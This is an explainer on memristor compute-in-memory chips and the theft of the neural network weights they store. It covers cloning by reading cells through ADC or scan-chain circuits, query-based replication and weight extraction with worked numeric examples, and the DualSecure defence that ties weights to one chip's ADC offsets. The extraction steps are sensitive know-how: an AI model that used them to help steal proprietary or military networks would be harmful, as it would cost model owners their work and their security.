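# Chip cloning, model extraction and weight obfuscation in memristor in-memory computing

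## How a memristor crossbar runs a neural network, and what a thief could take

Compute-in-memory (CIM) hardware does arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the numbers, whereas a conventional computer first moves them to a separate processor. CIM is used mainly for neural networks because a trained network consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Running the network means multiplying those weights by incoming data and adding up the products, often many millions of times per answer. A CIM chip can do this without constantly fetching the weights, which takes time and energy on ordinary hardware.

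Many CIM designs use memristors, two-terminal devices whose resistance depends on past voltages and serves as stored data. The most common form is resistive RAM (RRAM or ReRAM). Memristors are non-volatile, meaning that they keep their state without power, so a chip still holds its network in a warehouse, a discarded product or a competitor's lab. Model extraction means obtaining a network's architecture, weights or function without permission. Its most literal form is chip cloning, in which an attacker reads the weights from one chip and programs them into another. Many defences use obfuscation, which stores or wires the weights so that the chip gives wrong results to anyone without a secret key.

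### From voltages to a matrix product

A layer of a neural network takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes each output as a weighted sum, yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ·wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input i to output j. A simple nonlinear function usually acts on each sum before the next layer receives it. Computing all the sums means multiplying the vector of inputs by the matrix of weights, and this multiplication is most of the computation.

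A crossbar performs this multiplication with a grid of wires that has a memory cell at each crossing of a row and a column. Each cell stores its weight as a conductance, the inverse of resistance, measured in siemens (here microsiemens, µS). A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage and applies it to one row. Each cell multiplies that voltage by its conductance, because Ohm's law makes the current through the cell equal to their product. The currents from the cells in a column then add up on the shared wire, by Kirchhoff's current law. *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems* (Zou, Du and Kvatinsky, 2022) gives the resulting weighted sum as Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ·Gᵢⱼ, where Iⱼ is the column current, V is voltage and G is conductance.

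In a simple example, a crossbar has two rows and two columns, with 0.2 V on row 1 and 0.1 V on row 2.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 50 µS, giving 10 µA | 10 µS, giving 2 µA |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 20 µS, giving 2 µA | 80 µS, giving 8 µA |
| Column current | 12 µA | 10 µA |

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the bottom of each column turns the current into a number. The crossbar is appealing because it does the four multiplications and two additions at once, and a larger array needs no more steps than this one.

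*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) adds two corrections to the ideal formula for the current in a physical array. The wires use up part of the voltage before it reaches the cell, and the effective conductance differs from the programmed one because of device variation, slow drift and noise during reading. If the wires took 0.01 V from row 1 on its way to column A, the upper cell would pass 9.5 µA and the column would deliver 11.5 µA. An ADC with steps of 2 µA would output the same value with or without this loss. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of such error. In fully memristive networks, small nonlinearities barely affect accuracy but large ones can degrade it considerably, according to *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson,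 2023). Because of these physical deviations, two chips programmed with the same weights may behave slightly differently, which matters to anyone who wants to copy one onto the other.

### Signed weights, finer weights and larger layers

Conductance is never negative, but about half of a typical network's weights are. Zou and colleagues describe two common solutions. Differential mapping gives each weight a pair of cells and subtracts one current from the other. If columns A and B form such a pair, the crossbar above stores signed weights of 50 − 10 = +40 µS in row 1 and 20 − 80 = −60 µS in row 2. The output is 12 − 10 = 2 µA, which matches the direct calculation, 0.2 × 40 − 0.1 × 60. Bias-based mapping uses a single column and adds a constant to every weight. With a constant of 70 µS, the two weights become 110 and 10 µS, and the column outputs 23 µA. The circuit then subtracts the constant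 times the sum of the inputs, 70 × 0.3 = 21 µA, which again gives 2 µA. To convert stolen conductances into weights, a thief therefore needs to know which columns form pairs or what constant to subtract.

Memristors also have limited precision. The conductance of some changes gradually between two extremes, while others have only a few discrete levels. When a cell cannot hold a whole weight, designers spread the weight over several cells. With four-level cells (two bits each), an 8-bit weight of 180 splits into the base-4 digits 2, 3, 1 and 0, one per cell. The chip computes four column sums, digitally multiplies them by 64, 16, 4 and 1, and adds the results. Cells with more levels reduce the need to split weights. TetraMem, a Californian company that makes RRAM compute chips, says devices on its earlier 65 nm platform have thousands of conductance levels, a result it reported in *Nature*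 in 2023.

A bit-serial design splits the inputs in the same way. It feeds their binary digits to the rows one position at a time, with a fixed voltage for a 1 and none for a 0, so it doesn't have to produce many different voltages. In units of 0.1 V, the inputs in the example are 2 and 1, or 10 and 01 in binary. In the first cycle, only row 1 is on, and the columns deliver 5 and 1 µA. In the second, only row 2 is on, and they deliver 2 and 8 µA. The design doubles the first results, because they belong to the higher digit, and adds the second to get 12 and 10 µA, as before. An 8-bit input takes eight cycles.

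A useful network is far larger than one array. Fully connected layers map onto crossbars directly. For a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, the chip stores each filter as one column, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels fills 576 rows. Zou and colleagues call a crossbar with its converters and other peripheral circuits a processing element, but many chip designers call it a tile. A large layer occupies several tiles, and a shared buffer adds up their partial sums. In some designs, tiles send partial results straight to the next layer's tiles so that several layers can work at once. One research chip, described by IBM Research, has 64 tiles and combines analog multiplication with compact ADCs and digital computing blocks.

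Programming a memristor does not reliably produce the requested value, so weights are usually written by a procedure called write-verify. The chip applies a programming pulse, reads the cell, compares the reading with the target and repeats until the two agree closely enough. A cell with a target of 50 µS might pass through 41 and 47 before it stops at 50.4. To read one cell, the chip puts 0.2 V on its row and no voltage on the others, and a column current of 10 µA then means 50 µS. Huang and colleagues, whose 2020 work both reviews discuss, noted that arrays typically carry a high-resolution ADC for these readings. Lillis and colleagues conclude that anyone who can observe the programming, for example during a manufacturer's tests, can easily extract the weights. Because the chip already contains the circuit needed to read every cell precisely, a thief's remaining obstacle is getting access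 to it.

### What remains after power-off

Memristors are one type of non-volatile memory, and CIM designers also use ordinary volatile memory. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (Tisha and Guin, 2025) describes how the main types hold data. The last column is the most relevant to theft from a chip without power.

| Memory | What holds the data | After power-off |
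|---|---|---|
| Resistive (RRAM) | A conducting path through an insulator, whole or broken | Data remain |
| Phase-change | The crystalline or amorphous state of a thin film | Data remain |
| Magnetic (MRAM) | The relative direction of two magnetic layers | Data remain |
| Ferroelectric (FeRAM) | The electric polarisation of a material | Data remain, though under ten years in dense transistor-type cells |
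| Flash | Charge on an insulated gate | Data remain |
| SRAM | The state of a transistor circuit under power | Data vanish |

The non-volatile types differ in how much one cell can reveal. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) reports that the ratio between high and low resistance is only about 2–3 in magnetic cells. The ratio is roughly 10 in one type of RRAM, and often exceeds 100 in another type and in phase-change memory. A wide ratio leaves room for many distinguishable levels. A thief who reads a magnetic array will therefore mostly find single bits to reassemble into weights, while each cell in a multi-level RRAM array may hold a whole weight.

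Volatile memory only partly solves the problem. An SRAM chip must reload its weights at every start, so a copy has to be kept elsewhere, usually in the host device's storage, where a thief could steal it. But protecting stored files is a familiar security problem, and the owner can encrypt the copy while it is not in use. A non-volatile crossbar computes with the weights where they are stored, and its currents are correct only if the cells hold usable weights, so designers tend to leave them unencrypted.

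### Architecture, weights and function

A thief could take three separate things from such a chip. The architecture is the number, type, order and size of the layers. The weights are the values that training produced. The function is the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. In the small crossbar, the architecture is one layer with two inputs and two outputs, the weights are the four conductances, and the function is the mapping from input voltages to output currents, which turns 0.2 V and 0.1 V into 12 µA and 10 µA.

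A thief who obtains one of these does not automatically obtain the others. With the weights but not the architecture, the thief must still work out how the weights are ordered. The architecture alone saves a competitor some design effort but none of the training. A replication attack copies the function without reading any cells. The attacker collects input-output pairs from the victim chip and trains a substitute on them. The substitute's weights may look nothing like the originals, but that hardly matters to a buyer who only wants the product to work.

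The usual case for a stolen network's value is the cost of training, but the figures cited are a poor guide to the memristor chips in question. Zou and colleagues write that training a network from scratch may take days or months and cost more than a million US dollars, and they mention the 570 GB of filtered text behind GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Lillis and colleagues cite a forecast that training a single model will cost 500 million dollars by 2030. By comparison, TetraMem's newest design, the MLX300, holds up to 64 million four-bit weights (Peddie 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). That is 32 megabytes, and GPT-3 has about 2,700 times as many weights. Another TetraMem chip, with four megabytes of RRAM, suits small voice and vision models but not large language models, according to Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*.

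A small network can be worth stealing even if training it took little electricity. Its owner may have trained it on data that no competitor can collect, or spent months tuning it to one sensor. In work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, Lillis and colleagues consider networks that process radio signals, including ones that tell friend from foe or track targets. An enemy who stole such a network could use it, and could also more easily design inputs that fool the original. A network can also carry traces of its training data. Sorrentino and colleagues studied this for spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses, by reconstructing typical inputs from simulated memristor hardware. Noise in the weights reduced the leakage, but disturbances to the neurons' firing thresholds raised the similarity of the reconstructed images by up to 51.8%, so the imperfections of analog hardware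 do not reliably protect privacy.

### Attackers and their access

The typical attacker is someone who has bought or found a product containing the chip. They can choose inputs, record outputs and attach instruments to the power supply to measure power use, which can reveal what the chip stores or computes. Zou and colleagues note that commercial boards have M.2 and PCIe interfaces, the standard slots for expansion cards in computers, and that the chips have general-purpose pins. They reason that an attacker could also use these ports to get at the stored data. Whether a given product allows that depends on what its maker left enabled after testing.

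Specialists in a laboratory can also open the package, place fine probes on the circuits around the crossbar and read out individual weights, an attack that Huang and colleagues describe. Lillis and colleagues consider a nation state with an advanced laboratory and a captured device. Such an attacker needs money and skill, but perhaps only one chip, if all chips in a product line contain the same network.

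A foundry, which manufactures the chip to another company's design, sees the circuit layout but normally not the weights, which are loaded later. It could still alter the circuit so that the finished chip leaks them. Lillis and colleagues found very little research on such hardware Trojans in memristor circuits. They also list outside vendors of circuit blocks, testing firms and distributors as potential threats in the supply chain. The testing firm may be the most dangerous of these because it can be present while the write-verify circuit reads each cell. A distributor can keep a chip, and a remote user can try to replicate the model if the device answers enough queries.

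Zou and colleagues reduce these cases to two. The black-box attacker sees inputs and outputs but not the stored weights or the results of intermediate layers. This attacker may also exploit a side channel, a physical quantity such as power use or timing that leaks information. The white-box attacker can also read the stored weights. Concern about the white-box attacker began with memristors used as computers' main memory, where data theft after power-off is a recognised threat. The review extends this concern to compute chips, citing their data retention, their ports and the probing work. Its countermeasures against the black-box attacker hinder learning from queries or hide side channels, while those against the white-box attacker encrypt the weights, transform them or tie them to the individual chip.

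Other authors define these terms differently. Lillis and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also knows the architecture in advance, and they add a grey-box attacker with partial access. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its implementation details. An attacker who has read every conductance but lacks the secret key needed to interpret them is white-box by Zou and colleagues' definition, but has only partial knowledge by this stricter one. A defence that stops this attacker has therefore not yet been tested against the strongest one.

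### Which chips are exposed

The CIM chips that customers can readily buy in 2026 mostly lose their weights when powered off. The Dutch company Axelera AI sells its Metis chip on PCIe and M.2 cards, and SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250M+ funding round* (2026) describes the chip's computing arrays as SRAM in a crossbar arrangement. The European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) reports that the company has more than 500 customers. This is the best available hint of scale, although the figure is for customers, not chips.

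EnCharge AI, an American company, is bringing a different volatile design to the same kind of card. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) gives the target for its EN100 as 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts. The chip adds up charge on metal capacitors addressed by SRAM, according to an eeNews Europe interview with the company. *The 1000X Play for 2035?* (Gopalakrishnan, 2025) calls the technology "optimized for compute (not for storage)" and stresses that weights need not stay in place during computation. Gopalakrishnan is EnCharge's chief technology officer, so his criticism that RRAM, phase-change and flash designs suffer from noise and process variation comes from a competitor. His account of retention is uncontroversial, since neither SRAM nor a small capacitor keeps its contents for long without power.

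Non-volatile compute chips exist outside research. Mythic built the M.2 and PCIe boards that Zou and colleagues cited in 2022 as commercial memristive hardware. Their cells are flash transistors, which store charge and are not memristors in the strict sense, but they also keep the weights when the power is off, so the weights are equally exposed to theft. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) announces that Mythic's next generation will also use flash, with up to eight bits per cell and ten years of data retention at operating temperature.

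RRAM compute chips are at an earlier stage. TetraMem has manufactured its MLX200 on a commercial 22 nm process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and begun to validate it, with evaluation kits and samples targeted for the second half of 2026. In October 2026 it sent the 12 nm MLX300 design for manufacture. It has also built an experimental memristor chip with the memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, judged that chip promising on energy but not yet a demonstration of the design's full potential. Strangers therefore probably have few RRAM compute chips at the end of 2026. They would have more if the planned products succeed, because TetraMem's stated market is wearables, sensors and voice devices, which are easy to buy and take apart.

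This scarcity also affects research. NeuRRAM, an earlier RRAM chip from a group that included Stanford researchers, attracted attention partly because its makers measured all their reported benchmark results on hardware, which Stanford Engineering presents as unusual at the time. In security research, Lillis and colleagues say that one class of memristor circuit has seen few tests outside simulation for lack of available devices, and that two of the published schemes for protecting weights had been tested only in simulation. Access may improve. The memory company Weebit Nano now offers researchers a platform of real RRAM silicon for in-memory computing, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026).

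## Chip cloning: reading out the weights and programming another chip

Unlike a replication attack, which produces a substitute with different weights, chip cloning needs no training data and very little computing, but the thief has to probe the chip's internal circuits. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) describe both attacks on CIM hardware in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*. They expected more people to be capable of replication, because anyone who holds the chip can feed it inputs, while few can probe its circuits.

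To clone a chip, a thief first obtains the value of every cell, then programs those values into another chip by write-verify, as the maker did with the original. Encrypting the cells is a poor way to block the first stage, because the chip would then have to read each weight, decrypt it and multiply it digitally, which would lose the advantage of computing in memory.

If both chips are the same model, the thief can copy the weights cell by cell without knowing which columns form pairs or how the chip splits a weight into digits. The copy also needs settings from outside the crossbars, such as the order of the layers and the constants that the digital circuits use. Programming the second chip is probably easier than reading out the first, because any chip that accepts new weights already contains the circuits for programming them.

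### The dispute over reading the cells

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting Replication Attack against Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, considered a captured drone carrying a memristor chip and ruled out probing as "not possible". Memristors sit close together and can be stacked in layers, so a probe is hard to place without damaging neighbouring cells. This reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that probing individual cells is difficult.

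Huang and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty but pointed out that an attacker could instead target the output of the ADC, which is outside the dense array and reads each cell during write-verify.

A thief who sees the ADC output may not need the programming mode. In the two-row crossbar described earlier, column A delivers 12 µA when the inputs are 0.2 V and 0.1 V. If the thief lowers the first input to 0.1 V, the current falls to 7 µA. The 5 µA drop for 0.1 V gives the upper cell a conductance of 50 µS. The lower cell supplies the remaining 2 µA at 0.1 V, so its conductance is 20 µS. A column with 128 rows would take 128 suitable inputs. Coarse ADC steps blur such differences, but Huang and colleagues assumed cells with only two states, because most industrial processes offered nothing finer, and for those cells the thief only has to tell "on" from "off".

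Reading out the weights would still take considerable work. In Huang and colleagues' simulated design, each array of 128 × 128 cells has sixteen 5-bit ADCs, so 80 wires carry the results of a single array, and a network fills many arrays. A thief would probably look for a shared connection further along. Only the first layer takes its inputs from outside the chip, so for later layers the thief must either calculate the earlier layers' outputs or take control of the rows. Huang and colleagues did not test any of this, because their evaluation assumes the thief has already read every cell accurately.

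### Evidence from real devices

Most experiments on fabricated parts have used single cells or memory chips. In *Hardware Security of Emerging Non-Volatile Memory Devices under Imaging Attacks*, Huynh, Cherian and Ahn (2021) programmed RRAM cells to high or low resistance and examined them under a scanning electron microscope, but the images showed no clear difference. X-ray analysis, which identifies chemical elements, distinguished the two states because it detected oxygen only in high-resistance cells, where the conducting path through the oxide is broken. However, these cells were 2 and 5 µm wide, while modern memory cells typically measure tens to hundreds of nanometres. The experiment also distinguished only two states, which are far easier to tell apart than the many levels of an analog weight.

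Other imaging methods depend on the material. Tisha and Guin report that magneto-optical imaging does not work on RRAM made of hafnium oxide, which is not magnetic, but might work on nickel oxide. For phase-change memory, an attacker could remove the upper layers and scan the cells with a conductive needle.

CrossBar (2026), a company that sells RRAM security chips, hired a laboratory to read out one of its arrays. The laboratory tried removing layers, electron imaging, ion-beam milling and power analysis, but did not recover the contents. CrossBar has a commercial interest in this result, and its short account does not mention probing the read circuits, the most important route here. CrossBar also notes that an electron microscope can reveal the charge stored in flash. Flash-based compute chips such as Mythic's may therefore be easier to read directly than RRAM ones, although storing several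 bits per cell would make this harder.

A thief may be able to learn something about the stored data without opening the chip's package. Awal and Rahman (2025), in *DExiM*, measured the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of commercial resistive, ferroelectric and magnetic memory chips through their power networks. It varied with the stored data, even between values with the same number of ones. Their attack compares the target's measurements with reference measurements for known data, called templates. It is unclear whether this could distinguish millions of individual weights in a crossbar.

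None of these experiments recovered a network from a CIM chip, and a public demonstration of the complete attack, from readout to a working second chip, is hard to find. The threat is still plausible enough that designers keep working on defenses. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) addresses the same threat, and one of its proposals adds watermark columns so that owners can prove leaked weights are theirs.

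Ordinary digital accelerators have a related weakness in their test circuits. A scan chain links a chip's internal registers so that a tester can shift their contents out through a debug port. In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu consider a testing firm that uses this port to read the outputs of individual neurons. The firm finds an input that activates a neuron, raises that input slightly, and divides the change in output by the change in input to get the weight, much as in the crossbar example. In deeper layers, a single change to the input affects many neurons at once, so the firm uses the weights it has already recovered to calculate suitable inputs. On average, the attack needed 26.5 times fewer queries than a mathematical extraction attack from 2020, and its results were over 200 times more accurate.

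If a CIM chip's scan chain includes the registers behind its ADCs, a tester could get the same readings that Huang and colleagues expected a thief to obtain with probes. The maker can disable the scan port before sale, but that does not protect the weights from the testing firm.

### Fitting the weights to one chip's ADC errors

Huang and colleagues proposed DualSecure, a defence with two parts. The first shuffles the network's channels under a secret key to hinder replication. The second addresses cloning by making the weights work well on only one chip. It relies on the ADC offset, an error in the current at which an ADC switches from one output number to the next. The offset comes from small manufacturing differences between transistors, chiefly in the sense amplifier, which compares the column current with a reference.

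A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses the same kind of manufacturing variation to derive a chip-specific value. The cells also vary from chip to chip, but anyone programming them, including a thief, can correct this with write-verify. A thief cannot program the offset of a finished ADC.

Suppose an ADC should switch from 5 to 6 at 11 µA, but it switches at 11.6 µA on chip 1 and at 10.5 µA on chip 2. One input produces 11.2 µA, which should read as 6, and another produces 10.2 µA, which should read as 5. Chip 1 reads both as 5. The maker can fix this by changing the weights so that the two currents rise to 11.8 and 10.8 µA, which chip 1 reads correctly as 6 and 5. But a thief who copies the new weights to chip 2 gets 6 for both, although the second should be 5. A network has thousands of such sums, and errors in one layer pass into the next.

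The type of ADC affects how strong the protection is. A 5-bit flash ADC has 31 comparators, one for each boundary between output numbers. Each has its own error, so some boundaries are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel out. A successive-approximation (SAR) ADC uses one comparator repeatedly, halving the range of possible answers at each step. Its offset pushes every boundary in the same direction, so the errors add up. A SAR ADC therefore harms an unadjusted network more, which is why Huang and colleagues preferred it.

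They made other choices that an engineer would normally avoid. They picked a simple type of sense amplifier with relatively large offsets and kept its transistors small, which increases the mismatch. With very small transistors, however, retraining can no longer restore the accuracy. The compact circuits save space, and correcting each ADC's reference levels separately instead would need extra hardware.

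To adapt a network to a chip, the maker first loads the ordinary trained version into it. The maker then runs labelled images through the hardware, so that the real ADC errors affect each layer's results. Software compares the predictions with the labels and calculates how to change the weights, and write-verify reprograms the cells. These steps repeat until the network has adjusted to that chip's errors, which takes one or two epochs (passes through the training images).

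### The simulated results

Huang and colleagues tested the scheme in simulation with VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They estimated the offsets from circuit simulations of a 40 nm TSMC process. The original network was about 92% accurate in software. After retraining, it was about 91% accurate on the intended chip, but the same weights were only 40–70% accurate on other simulated chips, compared with 10% for random guessing. A thief could program many chips and keep the best ones, but even a chip with 70% accuracy would make more than three times as many mistakes as the original.

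The follow-up paper, *Exploiting Process Variations to Protect Machine Learning Inference Engine from Chip Cloning* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2021), reports a wider gap in accuracy between the intended chip and its clones. With a carefully chosen transistor size, the intended chip lost a little accuracy but kept 88–90%, while clones averaged 20–40%. Retraining took one epoch of 250 rounds.

Both sets of results depend on the simulated offsets being realistic. The 2020 study left out imperfections in the memory cells and assumed that the thief copies every weight exactly. On real hardware, programming errors could make clones worse. More precise ADCs would make clones better, and ADC designers normally work to reduce offsets, so a chip maker who adopts their improvements loses protection.

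### What the thief can still do with the weights

A thief can resell the stolen weights as software, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, though they expect the accuracy to suffer because the weights fit one chip's errors. This can be checked with data from a companion paper, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021), *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*. The paper is mainly about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, but in one test the team read the retrained weights out of a simulated chip and ran them as ordinary software, with no ADC errors. The table compares the accuracy on the simulated chip and in software for VGG-8 and for DenseNet-40, a forty-layer network. The number after each ADC type is the width-to-length ratio of its transistors, and a lower ratio means larger offsets.

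| ADC | VGG-8 on its chip | VGG-8 as software | DenseNet-40 on its chip | DenseNet-40 as software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR, 9 | 89.4% | 74.8% | 91.0% | 20.0% |
| SAR, 10 | 90.9% | 83.9% | 91.5% | 35.3% |
| Flash, 9 | 91.4% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 62.7% |
| Flash, 10 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

A thief who steals VGG-8 gets a fairly good software copy in every case. The stolen DenseNet-40 is nearly useless with the largest offsets but works quite well with the smallest. The same figures roughly indicate how the weights would perform on a chip with very accurate ADCs, which a thief could use instead of the victim's chip design. The cloning study used even smaller ratios, 5 and 6, so its software copies may be worse than those in the table.

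The thief can also try to repair the copy. The follow-up paper reports that, with 2-bit weights, each round of retraining changed an average of 0.02% of the cells, or at most 5% over 250 rounds. With 8-bit weights, the average was 0.142%, or at most about 36% over 250 rounds. A network with 2-bit weights therefore stays close to the original, which gives the thief a much better starting point than random weights.

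To repair a clone, the thief could repeat the maker's procedure on the second chip. This requires write access to its cells, access to the outputs of its layers, and a computer to calculate the changes. One or two epochs on a network of this size take little computation. Labelled data is harder to get. The maker used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the equivalent data for a commercial chip would probably be private. But a thief who still has the original chip can feed it images and use its answers as labels, which combines cloning with replication. The most important unknown about the defence is how many images this would take. None of the three papers reports a test in which the thief retrains the stolen weights.

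A thief who can read the ADC outputs might not need to retrain the software copy. Once the thief knows the weights, they can apply inputs that produce known currents and find where each ADC switches. Software could then reproduce the ADCs' errors, as the researchers' own simulations do, and should recover most of the original accuracy without labelled images. This would take many measurements, but only on one chip.

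The defence is stronger against mass copying, because each clone needs its own adjustment to work as well as the original. Without the defence, a thief can read one chip and program the result into thousands of others. The maker must also adjust every genuine chip, and do so again whenever the network changes, so the thief's main disadvantage is the lack of data.

### Drift and ageing in the rightful chip

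A network that fits one chip closely could also perform worse when that chip changes. Huang and colleagues treat the ADC offset as constant after manufacture. Even if the offset is constant, the currents that reach the ADC can change. Yang and colleagues describe two causes in memristors. The material gradually relaxes from its programmed state, and the small read voltages can shift the resistance slightly each time.

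Heat has a faster effect. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 40% fall in the ratio of "on" to "off" conductance in a fabricated 32 × 32 RRAM crossbar as the temperature rose from 300 to 400 K (about 27 to 127 °C). For another RRAM material, it models a fall in this ratio from 20 to 10 over the same range, with the "off" conductance unchanged. By that model, an "on" cell carries about a sixth less current at 60 °C than at 27 °C. With a fixed reference, a column current worth 24 ADC steps would drop to about 20, but a reference built from similar cells would change with temperature too and cancel some of the error.

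Heat and drift affect any analog CIM chip, and the cloning papers do not show whether retraining for ADC offsets makes a chip more sensitive to heat and drift. If accuracy fell, the owner would need to retrain the network with the chip in the loop again, but Huang and colleagues intend the chip to perform only inference after it ships. The owner would have to send the chip back or supply labelled data in the field, where a thief might intercept the data.

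RRAM cells that retain their bits for a long time can still drift enough to change a compute array's output. CrossBar calculates that RRAM rated for ten years at 125 °C would last 188 years at 100 °C, but this figure is for how long a stored one can be distinguished from a zero. In a compute array, small drifts in many cells can add up and push a column's current across an ADC boundary, even if no cell drifts enough to change its own bit.

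## Replication from input-output pairs, and memristors that wear away the answer

A thief who cannot probe a chip's circuits can still mount a replication attack, which needs only the inputs and outputs that an ordinary user sees. Fitting the weights to one chip's ADC errors does not hinder this attack, because the thief queries the original chip, where the weights work as intended.

### Training the substitute

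The thief gathers inputs of the kind the network normally handles, such as photographs or radio recordings, runs them through the chip and records the outputs. The thief then trains a new model on these pairs, using the chip's outputs in place of human labels. The thief compares the new model with the chip on inputs kept out of the training and collects more pairs if their outputs differ too often.

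Yang and colleagues studied this attack in their captured-drone scenario. Their thief can make unlimited queries but doesn't have the training data or the weights, and doesn't know what type of model the chip runs. They tested whether not knowing the model type matters, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original model was a support vector machine, which classifies inputs by drawing boundaries between the classes. The substitutes were another support vector machine; a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; and a nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the examples most similar to it. The substitutes approached the original's accuracy of roughly 90% after about 900 input-output pairs.

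For comparison, the team trained a model on the true labels, and it improved at about the same rate, so the chip's answers were about as useful as human labels. For digits, this saves the thief little work, since anyone can label 900 of them in an afternoon. It saves much more work for radio signals, which few people can label by eye. The experiment was also easy, because good networks exceed 99% on MNIST and the last few percentage points usually take far more data than the first 90.

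Zou and colleagues are less sure that a thief can ignore the type of model. They write that learning attacks would not easily succeed unless the attacker knows the network's structure, so they treat these attacks only as a way to steal the parameters. Both views can be right, because almost any classifier can learn small digit images, but a substitute for a deep image network probably needs a similar architecture to reach similar accuracy. Power measurements can supply some of the missing information about a network.

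### How much each output reveals

The number of queries needed to copy a chip depends heavily on what the chip outputs. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while ten 8-bit confidence scores carry up to 80 bits. The raw output of a single layer can reveal that layer's weights directly.

The two-row crossbar described earlier shows the worst case. If the thief puts 0.1 V on row 1 and nothing on row 2, columns A and B deliver 5 µA and 1 µA. Dividing by the voltage gives 50 and 10 µS, the two weights in that row. The same query on row 2 gives 2 µA and 8 µA, or 20 and 80 µS. These two queries reveal all four weights, and a wider crossbar would need no more, because each query reads every column at once. A layer with 784 inputs and 64 outputs has 50,176 weights, but 784 such queries would recover them all. That is fewer than the 900 pairs in the MNIST experiment, and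 it gives the thief the weights themselves.

A nonlinear function after the layer makes this slightly harder. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. If columns A and B form a differential pair, row 2 has a weight of −60 µS, and 0.1 V on that row alone produces −6 µA, which ReLU turns into zero. To get around this, the thief can also put 0.2 V on row 1, which contributes +8 µA. The sum is then 2 µA, and the thief can work out the negative weight from the drop from 8 µA to 2 µA.

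Now suppose the chip outputs only which column has the larger current. Column A wins when the voltage on row 1 is more than 1.5 times the voltage on row 2. The thief can learn only this ratio from the labels, and countless sets of conductances produce it. The thief can still find the ratio quickly by holding row 2 at 0.1 V and repeatedly halving the range of row 1 voltages that contains the point where the label changes, which is 0.15 V. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) prove that finding any straight boundary through the origin to within an error ε takes a number of chosen queries proportional to log(1/ε), or a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε. For an error of one in a thousand, that is on the order of ten chosen queries or a thousand random examples.

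These simple methods work on one layer, but a complete chip normally exposes only the last layer's outputs. Cryptographers have developed methods to calculate the weights of all layers from those outputs. The methods exploit the bend in ReLU, where a tiny change in input switches a neuron on and changes the slope of the output. *Train to Defend* (2025) reports that such attacks extract unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, and proposes a defence that the owner applies during training. The defence targets exact recovery of the parameters, so it may not hinder a thief who trains a substitute.

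Deep layers remain hard to extract when the attacker sees only labels. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a label-only method meant to run in polynomial time. A later paper (IACR, 2025) found that the method's assumptions require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the depth of the attacked layer. The later paper's method, CrossLayer Extraction, needs fewer queries because it uses interactions between neurons in different layers.

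These calculations are hard to use on a CIM chip because they depend on very small differences in the output, and a five- to eight-bit ADC rounds most of those away. The one-row queries tolerate coarse outputs much better. A chip maker can therefore gain a good deal of protection by reporting only the final label and keeping each layer's sums inside the package. That is harder if the host computer does part of the work, for example when the chip multiplies the matrices and a separate processor applies the nonlinear functions.

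### Noise and coarse converters

Analog noise does little to protect the weights, because a thief can repeat each query and average the readings. Suppose the current in column A fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 µA. At 0.1 V, a single reading then gives the upper cell's conductance only to within about 10 µS. Averaging reduces the error by the square root of the number of readings, so 100 readings bring it down to about 1 µS. The layer with 784 inputs would then require 78,400 queries instead of 784. A chip that processes 10,000 inputs a second would take about eight seconds to run them.

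The thief can get around the ADC's rounding by varying the input. Repeating the same input doesn't help, because without noise it always gives the same number. If the ADC on column A switches from one number to the next at 7 µA, raising the voltage on row 1 alone will trigger the switch at 0.14 V. Dividing 7 µA by 0.14 V again gives a conductance of 50 µS. With 256 possible input voltages, a binary search finds the switching point in eight queries. Columns switch at different voltages, so they share only some of the queries.

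Noise can even help the thief when the ADC is coarse. A steady current of 6.5 µA would always fall below the 7 µA boundary. With fluctuations of 1 µA, about 31% of readings land above it, and the thief can use this share to work out how far below the boundary the average lies. Fixed errors, such as voltage lost in the wires, do not average out, but a thief who wants the chip's function can leave them in the copy.

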